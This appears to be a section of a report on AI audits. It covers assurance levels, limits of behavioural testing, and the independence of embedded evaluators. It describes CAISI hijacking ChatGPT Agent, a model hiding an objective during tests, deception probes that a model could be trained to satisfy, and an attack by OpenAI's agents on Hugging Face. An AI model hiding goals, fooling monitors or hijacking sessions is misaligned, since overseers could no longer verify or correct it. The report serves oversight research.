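Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. An auditor can conclude with high assurance that a company's security is poor, so a high level doesn't mean that the model is safe. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

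| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly queries and some documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documentation | Differences between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with some access to internals, logs and staff | Negligence, selective reporting of test results | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
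| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and records | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with inspections and checks of the hardware | Deliberate deception, even fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

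They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but suggested that AAL-4 might be possible by late 2027 with enough investment. That timeline looks optimistic, because AAL-4 relies partly on hardware attestation, which researchers broke repeatedly in 2025 and 2026.

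These levels don't come with an error rate, unlike ε or the confidence level of a sampling certificate. Nobody knows how often an AAL-2 audit reaches a wrong conclusion. To find out, someone would have to plant known faults at companies and count how many the auditors missed, much as Anthropic did when it gave four teams a model with a hidden objective.

### Tracing one security claim to its evidence

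In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the test, which was meant to check whether the product's protections stop an attacker from taking over the agent's session. Early access helped CAISI's team understand the system's design, and the team later attacked the released version.

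CAISI found two flaws that could let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. CAISI at first thought other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and this succeeded about half the time.

This shows that the claim was false for that version of the product. It also shows why testing parts separately can mislead. The software flaws seemed harmless on the assumption that the other protections would hold. That assumption made those protections part of the trusted computing base (TCB), including some that relied on AI, even though nobody could say how often the AI-based ones would fail.

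A repair is also easy to test against the same attack, but passing that test provides almost no evidence about other attacks. OpenAI wrote the account to show that such cooperation works, but a company has little reason to invent a successful attack on its own product.

### What rules ask for and what tests can show

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compares the evidence that governments ask for with the evidence that outside evaluators can produce. It examines 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. Seventeen are rules and guidelines from 13 jurisdictions, and the other four, including a vetoed California bill, serve as comparisons.

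For each, they estimated the level of access needed to obtain the required evidence and the highest level that evaluators routinely get. The scale runs from outputs only, through documents and partial access to the model's internals, to full access and finally access by state bodies. An "audit gap" exists if evaluators routinely get less access than they need. They found a gap for at least some claims in every framework they rated. In three cases, evaluators generally lack the necessary access. In 16, special arrangements could partly close the gap. Singapore's AI Verify did best, because it mostly requires things that tests can measure.

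The ratings are weak evidence about what the laws demand. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the original texts, and they often inferred the demanding requirements themselves. For example, California's SB-53 requires developers to report on catastrophic risks. Seth and Sankarapu infer that a meaningful report would have to establish that a model has no hidden objectives, but they acknowledge that a developer can comply without doing so.

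Seth and Sankarapu's logical argument is much stronger and doesn't depend on the ratings. A model that hides an objective during a test gives the same answers as a model with no such objective, so the answers can't distinguish the two. They also consider tests sufficient to establish limits on robustness, which is right for a specified set of inputs but not for inputs an attacker chooses.

They propose that evaluators also examine the model's internals in three ways. The first is a linear probe, a simple classifier that checks the activations for signs of a property such as deception. The second is activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from another input to find which parts of the network cause a behaviour. The third is comparing the model before and after safety training. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging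 1% of honest ones.

An outside evaluator would repeat all three analyses inside a TEE, compare the results with thresholds set in advance, and publish them whether or not they supported the developer. Seth and Sankarapu think parts of this are feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but not yet for the largest ones. They also acknowledge that a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe.

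### The case for auditing anyway

Audits are useful even though they can't prove that a model has no hidden flaws. One working attack refutes a security claim, and outsiders have found attacks that developers missed. Auditors can also answer many important questions that don't depend on a model's hidden properties, such as who can copy the weights, whether staff carried out a required review, and whether the company reported all its test results.

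Audits can also check the assumptions behind stronger guarantees. For example, an auditor with VaultGemma's training code and logs could check the sampling and noise using far less computing power than a cryptographic proof of the whole run would need.

The prospect of an audit also discourages cheating. If a developer misreports 20 test results, an auditor who repeats a random 10% of the tests has about an 88% chance of checking at least one of the misreported results.

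Supporters point to aviation and medical devices, where regulators rely on safety cases and testing. Seth and Sankarapu reply that people understand how aircraft and medical devices fail much better than how AI models fail. They would keep tests of AI models but want laws to specify what such tests can establish. This would take little effort and would make it harder to present a clean test result as proof.

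### What the law requires

| Rule | In force | What it asks for | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | "Appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems | A result, but no absolute guarantee |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Since August 2025 | Documented attack tests, risk reduction, incident reports, adequate cybersecurity | Evidence and a process |
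| California SB-53 | Since January 2026 | A published safety framework, risk reports, incident reports | A process and published evidence |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Monitoring of models and an outside auditor or evaluator | A process |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | Made in September 2026, voluntary | Evaluators working inside the companies | Access to evidence |

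Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which would usually include a bank's credit-scoring model but not an assistant that only reports balances. Providers must take "appropriate" measures against poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Because the measures need only be appropriate, providers can comply even though nobody can rule out all such attacks on a large model. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, providers may assess their own compliance.

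These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Article requires developers to test their models by attacking them and to document the results, but it sets no maximum success rate for the attacks. A developer could therefore meet the testing duty even if its model fails the test, though it would then have to address the risk.

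SB-53 doesn't require an outside audit, but developers have to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. The law allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, although Seth and Sankarapu write that it has none. Another California measure, AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, proposed a public state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. It would regulate a process without requiring evidence about any model.

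Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The promise is voluntary, and NPR notes that evaluators still have no uniform rules.

### Who chooses, pays and edits the auditor

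In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said that evaluators inside AI companies should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), people familiar with the talks said that in early October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication.

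Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but doesn't seek to approve whole reports. But a trade secret, such as how a company trains its models, can also be the evidence for a risk.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that they can see source code, training data and unreleased models, depending on the assessment. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who says that none of them can read the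 company's internal messages. Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance.

Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz quotes a useful safeguard that lets Apollo report when OpenAI declines to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The arrangement is better than most earlier testing, and on Brundage and colleagues' scale it most resembles AAL-2. It gives Apollo less access than an employee has, and it would probably not expose a company determined to deceive.

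Time also limits audits. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, describes an earlier investigation in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It examined the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers had six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than people, so their conclusions depended partly on unverified models.

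Money can also affect an auditor's judgment. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

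An auditor may go easy on a client to be hired again, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues therefore want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company, and at AAL-3 and above they want someone other than the company to pay. Other fields commonly limit the income from one client to 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor that does one $1 million audit a year for a client would need total fees of at least $10 million to stay within the 10% limit. That is hard when only a few companies build the most advanced models.

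### Models that change after the audit

An audit covers a system as it was on certain dates, but developers keep changing their systems. The experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* said the time evaluators need often conflicts with commercial pressure to release quickly. A proof of inference or an attestation can help show that a company still serves the model the auditor examined. But the weights are only part of the system. If the bank gives its assistant an email tool, the assistant can send data to strangers even though its weights haven't changed.

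Brundage and colleagues suggest that every finding should state the conditions under which it holds, such as the model version, the safety filters and the available tools. The finding would lapse automatically if any of these changed significantly. Auditors would review a company's management once or twice a year, examine each major release or serious incident separately, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit.
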